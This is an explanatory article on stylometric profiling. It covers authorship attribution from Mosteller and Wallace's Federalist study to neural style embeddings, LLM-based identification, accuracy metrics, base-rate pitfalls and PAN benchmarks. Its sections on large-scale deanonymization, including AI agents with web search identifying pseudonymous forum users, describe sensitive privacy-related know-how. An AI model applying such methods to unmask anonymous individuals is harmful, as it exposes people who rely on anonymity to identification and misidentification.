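# Stylometric profiling with neural networks: identifying the author, date and place of a text, and how often it goes wrong

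## What stylometric profiling is and how its accuracy is measured

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to identify or describe an author. Stylometrists count features that writers seldom notice in their own prose, such as how often they use *of* and *by*, how long their sentences are and where they put commas, and compare the counts across texts. In 1890 the Polish philosopher Wincenty Lutosławski used such counts to work out the order in which Plato wrote his dialogues. Literary historians and forensic linguists later took up stylometry, and more recently online privacy researchers have too. Much of the work now uses neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from many examples. In 2026 researchers found that general AI models can sometimes name the writer of a single unsigned text.

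Stylometric profiling is a loose name for several tasks. Authorship attribution means deciding which person wrote a text, as when a teacher tries to work out which of three pupils wrote an unsigned note. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author, as when a bank clerk checks whether the customer who sent last year's letters also wrote today's. Author profiling infers traits of a writer, such as age or native language, as when a reader guesses that an online reviewer grew up speaking German. Dating estimates when someone wrote a text. For example, a grandchild sorting undated family letters might notice that some contain the word "wireless" and others "radio". Placing estimates where someone wrote a text, using clues such as "fortnight" and "colour", which suggest Britain.

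An investigator can use verification for attribution by repeating the yes-or-no test on every candidate. This becomes very unreliable when the list of candidates is long, for arithmetic reasons explained below.

### Why writing might identify its writer

All of these tasks assume that people repeat the same small choices when they write, and that different people make different ones. The evidence for this is good under controlled conditions. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey last revised in September 2026, describes an experiment in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on fixed topics. Given a text and two students, one of whom wrote it, a program that looked only at 60 function words picked the right student 81.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, it reached 88.1%. In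 another experiment, 18 people summarised the same source twice, thirty days apart. Each person's two summaries shared at least one string of seven to nine characters that appeared in nobody else's.

Function words are the grammatical words of a language: articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs. Analysts have no agreed list, and many simply take the 100 or 200 most frequent words in a collection, as *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) explains. Function words are useful partly because they occur in nearly every text, often enough to give a stable count. Spelling also helps, since a writer who prefers "organisation" to "organization" tends to stick with it.

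These habits can change over a writer's life. Wang cites a study of six nineteenth-century French novelists in which a verification program's average confidence in a true match fell from 0.949, for books published within a year of each other, to 0.811 for books fifteen years apart. Linguists also disagree about what the programs detect. Some think each person has an individual version of the language. Others think writers differ mostly in the register they choose, as when one columnist tells stories and another on the same newspaper argues a case. If the second view is right, a writer's "fingerprint" could change with a new assignment.

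### The Federalist Papers

The best-known demonstration concerns essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in New York newspapers in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the new US Constitution. The day before his fatal duel in 1804, Hamilton gave his lawyer a list of who had written each essay (Jeong and Rockova, 2025, *From Small to Large Language Models*). Madison contradicted the list in 1818, leaving twelve essays claimed by both men.

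In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to determine whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers by counting words. Sentence length didn't distinguish the two men, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. But Hamilton used *upon* about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace settled on 30 such words, mostly ordinary ones, and estimated each man's rate for each word from some 94,000 words of Hamilton and 114,000 of Madison.

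A simplified example of theirs shows how the method works. Suppose Hamilton writes *also* 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and a paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. We would expect 0.5 uses from Hamilton and one from Madison. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of seeing four as 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison. The ratio of these probabilities, called a likelihood ratio, is about 10 to 1 in Madison's favour. Suppose the same paper also has seven uses of *an*, against 12 expected from Hamilton and nine from Madison. That gives another 2.7 to 1 for Madison. The absence of *because*, which Madison uses very slightly more, gives 1.1 to 1 for Hamilton. If the words are independent, the ratios multiply, so these three ordinary words together favour Madison by about 24 to 1. Anyone who already had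 a view about who wrote the paper multiplies their starting odds on Madison by that figure.

With all 30 words, the evidence favoured Madison for all twelve essays. Mosteller and Wallace did not fully trust their own odds. Changing the assumed distribution of word counts changed the odds for one known Hamilton paper by a factor of 22,000, and they thought that even thousands to one might be "still a bit extreme" once a reader allowed for blunders and unusual events. After their corrections, the odds for Madison were weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1. They also tested the method on 98 papers of known authorship, and their main analysis attributed every one correctly. However, the word rates had come from those same papers, which made the test easier to pass.

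When TIME reported the study in 1962, it objected that Hamilton might have written the essays and Madison might have edited them, striking out each *upon*. Mosteller and Wallace answered that matching Madison's rates on so many words would have taken an enormous rewrite. Rudman (2012) still dissents from the consensus and argues that many of the twelve, if not all, were collaborations. That claim is harder to test with a method that can only choose between Hamilton and Madison. As a choice between the two men, the result has held up. Jeong and Rockova tested it again with modern language models, but their best classifier was a small statistical one that used function words, and it also pointed to Madison.

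### Style and content

Mosteller and Wallace excluded the word *war* because its rate reflected the subject and not the author. Hamilton and Madison both used it often when writing about armies and hardly at all when writing about voting. This example shows the difference between cues of style, meaning how a person writes, and cues of content, meaning what the person writes about, knows or mentions.

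Style and topic are hard to separate. Wang reports a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which four of ten common function words varied with the topic. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that did not, a program's accuracy at telling politics from culture fell from 79.5% to chance, but its accuracy at telling the two writers apart fell only from 96% to 93%, so the remaining measures did capture style. In other tests, performance drops much more when topic is controlled. One verification model for Reddit comments scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.58 when the different-author pairs came from the same conversation and so shared a topic. This problem, in which a system that recognises topic is credited with recognising style, is called the topic confound.

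Neural systems use both style and topic to identify authors unless prevented. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2, an AI model from Anthropic, who had written a new short story. It correctly answered Joyce Carol Oates, and its explanation cited both her clipped, subject-dropping sentences and her theme. They also tried to separate the cues, using 34 recent research papers and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given five topic keywords and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, the model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named an author 76% of the time. It therefore reached most of its full-text accuracy without the body of the paper, though the sample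 is small and an abstract also contains some stylistic cues.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe a system for deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person. The system relies mainly on content, largely the jobs, places and interests that people mention in passing. Whether content or style gives the writer away doesn't matter to someone who wants to stay anonymous, but it matters to a historian, because content can't reliably tell apart two colleagues arguing for the same constitution.

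### Scoring the answers

In a closed set, the true author is known to be on a list of candidates, as in the Federalist problem, which has two. In an open set the author may be anyone, so a system must be able to return "none of these" or no answer at all. A closed set is a much easier test because the right candidate only has to fit better than the others, even if the fit is poor. In *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals*, Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues (2019) got nearly perfect accuracy from a simple classifier on a closed set of Victorian writers, but needed more robust methods when the set was open and the pool of candidates was large.

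When a system can decline to answer, its accuracy is described by two numbers, precision and recall. Precision is the share of its identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of all identifiable people whom it correctly identifies. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web search the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, after removing names and links. The agent correctly identified 226 people, named the wrong person 25 times and almost always gave no name for the rest. Its precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%, and its recall was 226 out of 338, or 67%. All of these users had linked their real identities to their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Raising precision usually lowers recall. When the same researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, their best method found 54%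 of people at 90% precision and 45% at 99% precision.

The false positive rate is the share of non-matching cases that a system wrongly declares a match. People often confuse it with the share of declared matches that are wrong, which is usually much larger when true matches are rare.

Top-k accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true author is among the system's k best guesses. In one of the Reddit experiments by Lermen and colleagues, the right account was among the top 15 out of 10,000 for about 80% of users. Such a list would be very useful to an investigator with time to check 15 people, but it would not identify the author on its own, since at least 14 of the 15 are the wrong person.

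A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that seven in ten of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident on recent public texts, with an average stated confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. Its confidence was still informative, because answers at 25% or above were right 87% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an openly downloadable Chinese model, had the highest average confidence of the five models compared and performed very poorly.

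### One per cent of 10,000 people

Suppose a company receives an anonymous letter and uses a verification tool to compare it with the emails of each of its 10,000 employees. The tool has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the people who didn't write the letter. At most one employee wrote it, so the tool wrongly flags about 100 people. If the author is an outsider, all of the matches are false. If the author is an employee and the tool is certain to flag them, the list has about 101 names, and the chance that any given name is the right one is about 1%.

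The same tool would be strong evidence if other facts had already narrowed the question to one suspect, with even odds that this person wrote the text. A match would then raise the probability of authorship from 50% to about 99%. The difference is due to the base rate, meaning how common true matches are among the cases examined.

Lermen and colleagues write the relationship out for a system that searches a pool of candidates for each anonymous account:

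Precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool. Of those accounts, the system identifies a share T correctly and names the wrong person for a share W. Of the remaining accounts, it names someone for a share F. If T is 50%, W is 5% and F is 1%, precision is 91% when every owner is in the pool, 78% when one in ten is, 32% when one in a hundred is, and about 5% when one in a thousand is.

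An operator can reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find about 9% of those accounts at 90% precision. This estimate is uncertain because it requires a false positive rate of around one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to establish a rate that low.

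### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an especially poor measure in the company example. The tool is right about 99% of the time, but a tool that answered "no" for every employee would be right 99.99% of the time and would never find anybody.

Accuracy depends just as much on the number of candidates. Wang cites one classical method that was close to 100% accurate when choosing between two authors and 46% accurate when choosing among 10,000 bloggers. The second result is arguably more impressive, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two candidates and 0.01% of the time with 10,000. Giving a model a list of candidates can also change the result. Desai and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.2 on 2,000 anonymous reviews from a machine-learning conference. It correctly named the reviewer 55% of the time without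 a list and 76% of the time when given the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the text. A study in Wang's survey found that reliably attributing English novels by word frequencies took at least about 5,000 words, and that more than 60% of attributions were false at 1,000 words. Newer systems need less text, but length still matters. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, with about 30 stories in each group. A claim of "90% accurate" could describe choosing between two novelists with whole books to compare, which would be fairly ordinary, or finding one forum user among thousands from a few comments, which would be extraordinary.

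## How neural networks learn to recognise a writer

Mosteller and Wallace chose their 30 words by hand and calculated each word's weight with a statistical formula. A neural network also adds up weighted evidence, but its weights come from training. A program feeds it texts whose authors are known, measures the error in each answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The designs below differ mostly in how much writing they need from each candidate and in how far people can check how the network reached its answer.

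### Networks fed with counts

The networks of the 1990s were small and took in only numbers that researchers had already counted from the text. Oakes, in *Ant Colony Optimisation for Stylometry*, describes two that were used to attribute the *Federalist* papers. One took in the rates of eleven function words, including *upon*, *there* and *may*. The other, by Kjell, took in the rates of all 676 possible pairs of adjacent letters, so researchers did not have to guess beforehand which words would matter. Both networks multiplied the inputs by weights, combined the results in a middle layer, and combined those again into two outputs, one for Hamilton and one for Madison. The middle layer lets a network use combinations of features, for instance by treating a high rate of *on* as a sign of Madison only when *upon* is rare.

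Letter pairs get more data out of a short text than whole words do. The word "author" contains five of them, as Wardle (1997) points out in *A New Stylometric Technique for the Investigation of the True Authorship*. The extra data mattered because Wardle was investigating whether Christopher Marlowe influenced three early Shakespeare plays, and scholars accept only three plays as undoubtedly Marlowe's.

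Matthews and Merriam (1993), in *Neural Computation in Stylometry I*, trained a network on Shakespeare and John Fletcher, his successor at the King's Men theatre company. According to their account, reproduced in Fisher's *Stylometry* (1997), the network assigned Acts I and V of *The Two Noble Kinsmen* to Shakespeare and most of the rest to Fletcher, as many scholars do. Its output also suggested that Shakespeare had helped with Act IV. The network classified *The London Prodigal* as strongly Fletcherian, but that result is harder to interpret. Networks of this kind have no output for "none of these", so a play by a third writer would probably still have looked more like one of the two than the other. Wardle partly addressed this problem by also measuring how far each play lay from its nearest training sample.

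Anyone can check the inputs to these networks by counting them again, but the weights are hard to interpret. Oakes preferred a program that produced readable rules, such as "if *upon* occurs more than 2,199 times per million words, choose Hamilton". The rules agreed with the consensus for Madison only 79% of the time. Kjell's networks attributed between zero and three of the twelve disputed papers to Hamilton, depending on how Kjell set them up.

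### Style embeddings

A network with one output for Hamilton and one for Madison cannot identify any other author. A style embedding avoids this problem. It is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts by the same author. The network can assign one even to a text by a person who was not in its training data.

*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, a widely used network trained on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction. The Reddit version used comments by a million people who had each posted at least 100. LUAR takes up to 16 short texts by one person and reads 32 consecutive words or word fragments from each. It passes them through a transformer, a type of network that represents each word based on the words around it, and condenses the results into 512 numbers. It learns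 which features to use during training. Researchers can train it on so many people because it needs only usernames as labels.

Training is contrastive: the network learns by comparing texts that share an author with texts that don't. In each round, the researchers picked 128 authors at random and took two collections of texts from each, so every collection had one correct partner and 254 incorrect ones. Training adjusts the weights to bring each collection closer to its partner than to the others.

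Closeness here means cosine similarity. If we treat each list of numbers as an arrow, the cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. We calculate it by multiplying the matching numbers, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of both arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24/25, or 0.96.

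The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Kirby (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, writes it for a single text as follows:

Loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ) ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the text and its partner by the same author. Each s₋ is the similarity between the text and one by somebody else, and Σ adds up the s₋ terms over all the other authors' texts in the batch. The temperature setting τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct partner when it has to pick which of these texts has the same author. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

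Suppose Ann wrote text 1, a complaint about a bus route, and text 2, a recipe. Ben wrote text 3, another complaint about the bus route. A network trained only on general language might give the two complaints a similarity of 0.7 and Ann's two texts only 0.6. With τ at 0.1, the fraction for text 1 is 403 / (403 + 1,097), or 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Suppose that after the network is trained to recognise writers, the similarity is 0.75 between Ann's two texts and 0.45 between the two complaints. The fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

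Rivera Soto and colleagues set τ to 0.01, so a gap of 0.01 in similarity counts as much as a gap of 0.1 does in this example. Texts that are already clearly different then add almost nothing to the loss, and training concentrates on texts by other writers that the network still rates as similar.

### Choosing the wrong answers

What a network learns depends heavily on which texts by other people it has to reject. If Ben's text had been about football, the network could have separated it from the bus complaint by its subject. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tested this using 210,000 groups of three Reddit posts. Each group had two posts by one person and one post by someone else, which came from the same conversation, from the same forum or from anywhere on Reddit. For some of the networks they used a simpler loss, the triplet loss:

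Loss = max(0, d(1,2) − d(1,3) + margin)

In this formula, d is the distance between two texts (1 minus their cosine similarity), and the margin was 0.5 in the main results. For Ann and Ben after training, the loss is 0.25 − 0.55 + 0.5, or 0.2. Training would continue until Ann's two texts were closer to each other than to Ben's by at least 0.5.

Wegmann and colleagues then gave each network a sentence and two alternatives, one matching the sentence's style and the other its content. Before any training on authorship, the network picked the style match 5% of the time. This rose to 24% after training with unrelated posts as the wrong answers, and to 42% with posts from the same conversation, which control for topic. Even the best network chose the style match less often than the 50% expected from random guessing. The test is hard because a sentence with the same content usually shares many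 words with the original.

Some of the groups into which the best network sorted posts had distinctive punctuation. In one group, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark, compared with 37% elsewhere. In another, 90% used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, and almost no posts in the other groups did. These patterns are real, but the type of apostrophe may depend more on the writer's phone than on their writing style.

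Some evidence also suggests that embeddings like LUAR can capture style. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, blanked out every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb in the training texts, nearly half of all the words. Networks trained on what remained were usually only slightly worse at finding authors in ordinary text, so they must have learned to use something besides subject matter. This doesn't show how far a network trained on full text relies on style, since nothing in its training discourages it from using subject matter when that makes an author easy to identify.

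Wang's survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained classifiers on parallel Bible translations, which let them control how content and style went together. A classifier trained on data in which content was enough to predict the answer scored 95% when that remained true, but only 55% when content no longer helped, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier trained on data in which content didn't help scored 87% in both conditions. The survey also describes a benchmark on which LUAR was the best at finding authors but scored only 0.106 for independence from content. A network trained on the same-conversation principle scored 0.323 for independence but was much worse at finding authors. No system did well on both, so success at finding authors is weak evidence that an embedding measures style.

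Embeddings are also less accurate on kinds of writing they weren't trained on. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that a network trained on Reddit placed the right Amazon reviewer among its top eight guesses 69% of the time, against 83% for one trained on Amazon reviews. The drop was much larger in the other direction, where a network trained on Amazon reviews scored 24% on Reddit users, against 66% for one trained on Reddit. The researchers concluded that such models are in general not universal, and attributed the Reddit-trained network's better transfer to the amount of text on Reddit and the variety of subjects its users discuss.

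### From similarity to a decision

To verify a pair of texts, an analyst needs a threshold, the similarity above which the pair counts as a match. With a threshold of 0.6, Ann's two texts match after training and the two bus complaints do not. Wegmann and colleagues point out that cosine similarity has no natural default threshold. Kirby chose the one that gave the best balance of precision and recall on 20,000 pairs of fan fiction stories, half of which shared an author. A threshold chosen this way suits cases where half of all pairs match, but it would be far too lenient for the earlier example of one anonymous letter and 10,000 employees. *Combining style and semantics for robust authorship verification* (van Leeuwen, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2025) used 20% matching pairs as a more realistic mix, though matches are much rarer than that in many real searches.

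If no candidate's text passes the similarity threshold, an embedding system names nobody. It can compute a similarity from one sample per candidate, although more text makes the result more reliable. Training the network beforehand takes a lot of data.

An alternative is to put both texts into one network and train it to answer yes or no to whether the same person wrote them. This lets the network compare the texts word by word, but when Kirby trained five transformers both ways, the contrastive version did better every time, probably because it learns from many wrong answers at once. The contrastive version also needs much less computation. Comparing 10,000 texts with each other takes 10,000 embeddings and some quick arithmetic, while a yes-or-no network would have to process about 50 million pairs. Kirby's comparison covers only fan fiction. An older yes-or-no system that took in more of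 each story did better than Kirby's contrastive version of the same transformer, so the amount of text can matter more than the design.

It is difficult to check why a network gives a text a particular embedding. Wang and colleagues stress that only the distances between embeddings are meaningful, not the individual numbers in them. Software can highlight the words that seem to have influenced a result, but they warn that these are not guaranteed to be the words the network relied on. Other researchers have tried to build embeddings that people can read. LISA, one of the systems compared in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026), gives a text 768 scores, each for a named trait such as using simple language. These scores are easier to dispute, but they imitate judgements by GPT-3, an early large language model, so a reader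 still has to check whether the text has the trait. Van Leeuwen and colleagues add counts of things like punctuation and sentence length to a transformer's output. The counts improved performance and anyone can verify them, but it is still hard to see how the network combines them.

### One language model per author

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next word, based on the words so far. To judge whether Ann or Ben wrote an unsigned note, an analyst can train one model on each person's writing and see which model predicts the note better.

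The usual measure is perplexity, which *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) defines as the probability of the text raised to the power −1/n, where n is the number of words. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the words higher probabilities. For example, if Ann's model gives the words of a three-word note probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the note has a probability of 0.01 and a perplexity of 4.6. If Ben's model gives them 0.25, 0.1 and 0.04, the probability is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10, so Ann is the better candidate. The ratio of the two probabilities, 10 to 1, is a likelihood ratio like those Mosteller and Wallace calculated, except that a language model takes word order into account.

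Raw scores can mislead because some models predict almost any text less well than others do. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) corrects for this by measuring each author's model on a separate set of texts, adjusting its scores, and choosing the author with the lowest adjusted perplexity. The choice of those separate texts matters. Wang's survey describes a system with a similar correction that averaged about 77% on 21 authors, against 45% for a simpler classifier, when it used unlabelled texts from the test itself. An investigator with one anonymous letter might not have many comparable texts to use. Differences in genre can also make the method fail. A related system from 2015 won a verification contest in English and Greek but did poorly in Dutch, which its author blamed on a large difference in genre between the known and disputed texts.

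This design needs a substantial sample from every candidate, and adding a candidate means training another model. One of the models will always have the lowest perplexity, so the basic method always picks a candidate, even if none of them wrote the text. An analyst could allow for that possibility by requiring the lowest perplexity to be some margin below that of a model of the general population. The reasons for a result are easier to check than with an embedding, because the score is built from one probability per word and the analyst can list the words that favoured Ann over Ben. It is still unclear why a model gave a word a particular probability.

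### Large language models: comparing and recalling

Large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude are trained on vast amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. To identify an author, users can either paste the disputed text into the prompt with samples from each candidate and ask which is most similar, or supply the text alone and ask who wrote it. In the second case, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

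Comparison needs no special training and as little as one sample per candidate, but the results vary a lot with the instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024), performance rose as the prompts gave more guidance about language. Wang's survey reports that this guidance alone raised one model's score from 37 to 87 out of 100 with ten candidates, and that doubling the number of candidates lowered the score by 24 points. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) used software to measure features such as average sentence length and vocabulary size, then included the figures in the prompt. This helped GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, only modestly, but people can at least check the measurements.

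As a control, Habib and colleagues asked three small open models to choose between anonymous author labels without any writing samples. The best model was right 43% of the time with three authors and 8% with 15, compared with 33% and 7% for guessing. This is expected because an anonymous label contains no information to compare or recall. Adding samples or descriptions of each author's style improved the results, but comparing LISA embeddings worked better than prompting these models.

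For recall, the investigator needs only the text, but success depends on training exposure, meaning how much of a person's writing, or writing about them, the model has probably seen in training. A model can't name a letter writer who has published nothing and whom nobody has written about, unless the letter reveals the name. Zhang and Zhang asked their system to list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles, using web search and the model's own memory. The true author was on the list 1.2% of the time. When they gave the system a prepared database of journalists and their articles, this rose to 78%. Newer models recall far more, as Desai and colleagues found with the anonymous conference reviews.

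The two methods can overlap. The list of reviewers' names that raised the model's accuracy in that experiment contained no writing to compare, so it only narrowed down what the model had to recall. If the samples in a comparison carry the names of famous writers, the model may also use what it learned about them in training. To test comparison alone, researchers have to remove the names, and even then the model may recognise a published sample.

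A model may also identify an author by recalling the text rather than recognising the style. Wang's survey cites a study in which a model further trained on 27 literary authors relied partly on passages it had memorised. If a model correctly names the author of a paragraph from *Moby-Dick*, that may only show that the book was in its training data. The most informative tests therefore use texts that were not public when the model was trained.

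A large language model can reply "none of these" or "I don't know" in either case. Unlike with an embedding's threshold, users don't know how confident the model has to be before it names someone, and the answer may change with the wording of the question. Users can ask for a percentage, but they have to test whether those percentages are calibrated.

### Whether to believe the explanation

Unlike an embedding, a large language model can generate a written explanation of its answer. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, count this as a key advantage that makes attribution more transparent. An explanation does give people specific claims to check, but nothing in the way the model works ensures that the explanation describes how it reached the answer. A model that names an author because it memorised a passage can still write a plausible paragraph about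 sentence rhythm. According to Wang's survey, descriptions of style that models write directly from a text are prone to bias and hallucination (made-up content).

Suppose a model attributes an anonymous letter to Ann and gives its semicolons and the phrase "by and large" as the reasons. An investigator can check whether the letter contains them and whether Ann uses them more often than other people do. If both are true, they are decent evidence that Ann wrote the letter, however the model reached its answer. But the attribution may still depend on something else, such as a mention of her village. To find out, the investigator would have to remove the semicolons and the phrase, run the model again to see whether the answer changes, and then do the same with the mention of the village. As a control, the investigator could also change an equal amount of text that the explanation didn't mention,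 because heavy rewriting of any kind could hide an author.

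## Benchmark tests: choosing an author from known candidates

Researchers compare these designs on benchmarks, which are sets of texts with known authors. In an attribution benchmark, the list of candidates usually includes the right author. In a verification benchmark, the system gets pairs of texts, and usually half of the pairs share an author. Many of the accuracy figures quoted for stylometry come from tests like these.

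### A hundred thousand blogs

Until 2012, researchers who relied on style alone had told apart at most about 300 authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised that to 100,000. They removed a few posts, typically three, from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program try to identify which of the 100,000 blogs they came from. The program reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers, such as the rate of each function word and the frequency of words in capitals. The researchers left out features that would reveal a post's subject.

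According to Narayanan's own summary, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the program's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with once in 100,000 times for a random guess. The right blog was among its top 20 guesses in 35% of cases. The average blog had 20 posts to compare with, and accuracy rose to between 30% and 35% for blogs with 40 to 50. When the program answered only if it was confident, over 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only about 10% of the authors.

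In those tests, the anonymous posts and the known ones came from the same blog. To test the program across different blogs, the researchers searched 3.5 million Google profiles for people who listed more than one blog and found about 2,000 pairs. They treated one blog in each pair as anonymous and had the program look for the other among 99,999 blogs. Accuracy fell to about 12%. When the program could decline to answer, precision was just over 50% and recall about 6%. This test is closer to what an investigator faces, since someone who posts anonymously about politics may have signed only a cooking blog. It is still a favourable case, because both texts were blogs and the matching blog was always in the pool.

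### PAN and HIATUS

PAN is a workshop series that has run contests in text forensics since 2007. In most, participants submit software and the organisers run it on texts the participants haven't seen. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues count 82 contests so far in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026). PAN included open-set tests from early on. In its *Authorship Attribution 2012* (2012), for example, a program could answer "None of the Above".

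*Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) reviews the verification contests, which have a mixed record. In 2013 the best entry was a version of the impostors method. This method repeatedly compares the disputed text with the suspect's writing and with texts by other people, the impostors, ignoring a different random part of the features each time. It declares a match only if the suspect's writing is consistently the closest. A neural network called ADHOMINEM won in 2020. In 2022, when the two texts in a pair could be of different kinds, such as an essay and an email, every entry did worse than a simple program that compared counts of short strings of characters.

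Winning a contest also didn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Nini and colleagues tested ADHOMINEM, a contest winner, on twelve other collections of English texts. It scored between 49% and 67%, when guessing would score 50%. They adapted it to each collection with at most 1,776 training pairs, which may have been too few for a large network.

PAN last ran its verification contest for human authors in 2023. The contest that replaced it, on whether a human or an AI model wrote a text, had 34 teams in its first year (*Overview of PAN 2024*, 2024). In the 2026 contest closest to authorship attribution, programs have to find each sentence where the author changes, without samples of the authors' other writing. The organisers admit in PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) that data from before 2023 covered so many topics that participants could use a change of topic as a sign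 of a change of author. They now provide an easy set with varied topics, a medium set with less variety and a hard set in which every sentence of a document is on the same topic.

In 2022, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure). Its teams build software to attribute texts across different genres and topics and to give reasons that an analyst can check. They also build software that rewrites a text to hide its author.

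### How a shared topic inflates a score

The topic confound in PAN's tests is easy to create by accident. Suppose a researcher builds a verification test from blogs, taking each matching pair of posts from the same blog and each non-matching pair from two random blogs. Two posts by a gardening blogger are probably both about gardening, while two random blogs usually have little in common. Say the posts share a subject in 80% of the matching pairs and 10% of the others. A program that ignores style and declares a match whenever the subjects agree will be right about 80% of the matching pairs and 90% of the others. If the test has equal numbers of each, the program's accuracy is 85%, and the researcher may well conclude, wrongly, that it recognises writers.

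In a cross-topic test, the matching pairs are on different subjects and the non-matching pairs are on the same subject, so this program, which judges only by subject, gets every pair wrong. If every text is on the same subject, it declares a match every time and scores 50%. A program that used only style would score about the same on all three tests. Most real systems use both style and subject, so their scores fall, but not as far.

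Leaving out the obvious topic words doesn't always solve the problem. Many systems count four-character strings, and Nini and colleagues point out that "f th" occurs in "if the" and "of the", which reflect grammar, but also in "elf theme" and "grief therapy". They cite a large 2020 study in which systems using raw counts of short strings did no better than chance when the two texts came from different domains.

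Their own experiments show how much a modern network can depend on content. They tested LUAR, a style embedding trained on Reddit comments, on ordinary text and on text whose content words had been replaced with labels such as NOUN and VERB. The labels reduced its accuracy from 81% to 58% on news articles and from 90% to 79% on blog posts. The loss of topic information probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the choice between "buy" and "purchase" is also a matter of style, and LUAR was not originally trained on text full of labels. But on a collection of question-and-answer posts where the topics had to differ, the content words were misleading, and replacing them with labels raised accuracy from 61% to 68%.

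A change of genre can lower accuracy as much as a change of topic. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, found that the best methods of the time did worse when the known and disputed texts came from different platforms. The choice of comparison texts by other writers, called impostors, matters too. Nini and colleagues describe a test of the impostors method on chat logs. Accuracy was 92% when the impostors' texts were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs and 54% when they were business emails or academic articles. Only the impostors' texts changed between these tests. When those texts are business emails, almost any two chat logs look as if one person wrote them, because they are much more like each other than like the emails.

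### A grammar model compared with LUAR

Nini and colleagues also built a method that leaves out content from the start, called LambdaG. It isn't a neural network. It first replaces content words with labels, so that "the dog chased a cat" becomes "the NOUN VERB a NOUN". It then counts which words, labels and punctuation marks follow which in the suspect's known writing, looking back up to nine places, and uses the counts to estimate the probability of each next item. It builds 100 more models in the same way from random samples of other people's sentences, each sample as large as the suspect's. The score of a disputed text adds up a comparison for every item in it:

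λ = Σ average of log [ P(item, suspect's model) / P(item, reference model) ]

The average is over the 100 reference models, and Σ adds up the logarithms over the whole text. Suppose the text contains "and yet" followed by a comma. If the suspect's model gives "yet" after "and" a probability of 0.04 and the reference models give it 0.01, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. If the suspect's model gives the comma 0.1 and the reference models give it 0.2, the ratio is a half and its logarithm is −0.69. The total of 0.69 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1 for the suspect. An analyst can colour each word by its contribution to see which phrases produced the result.

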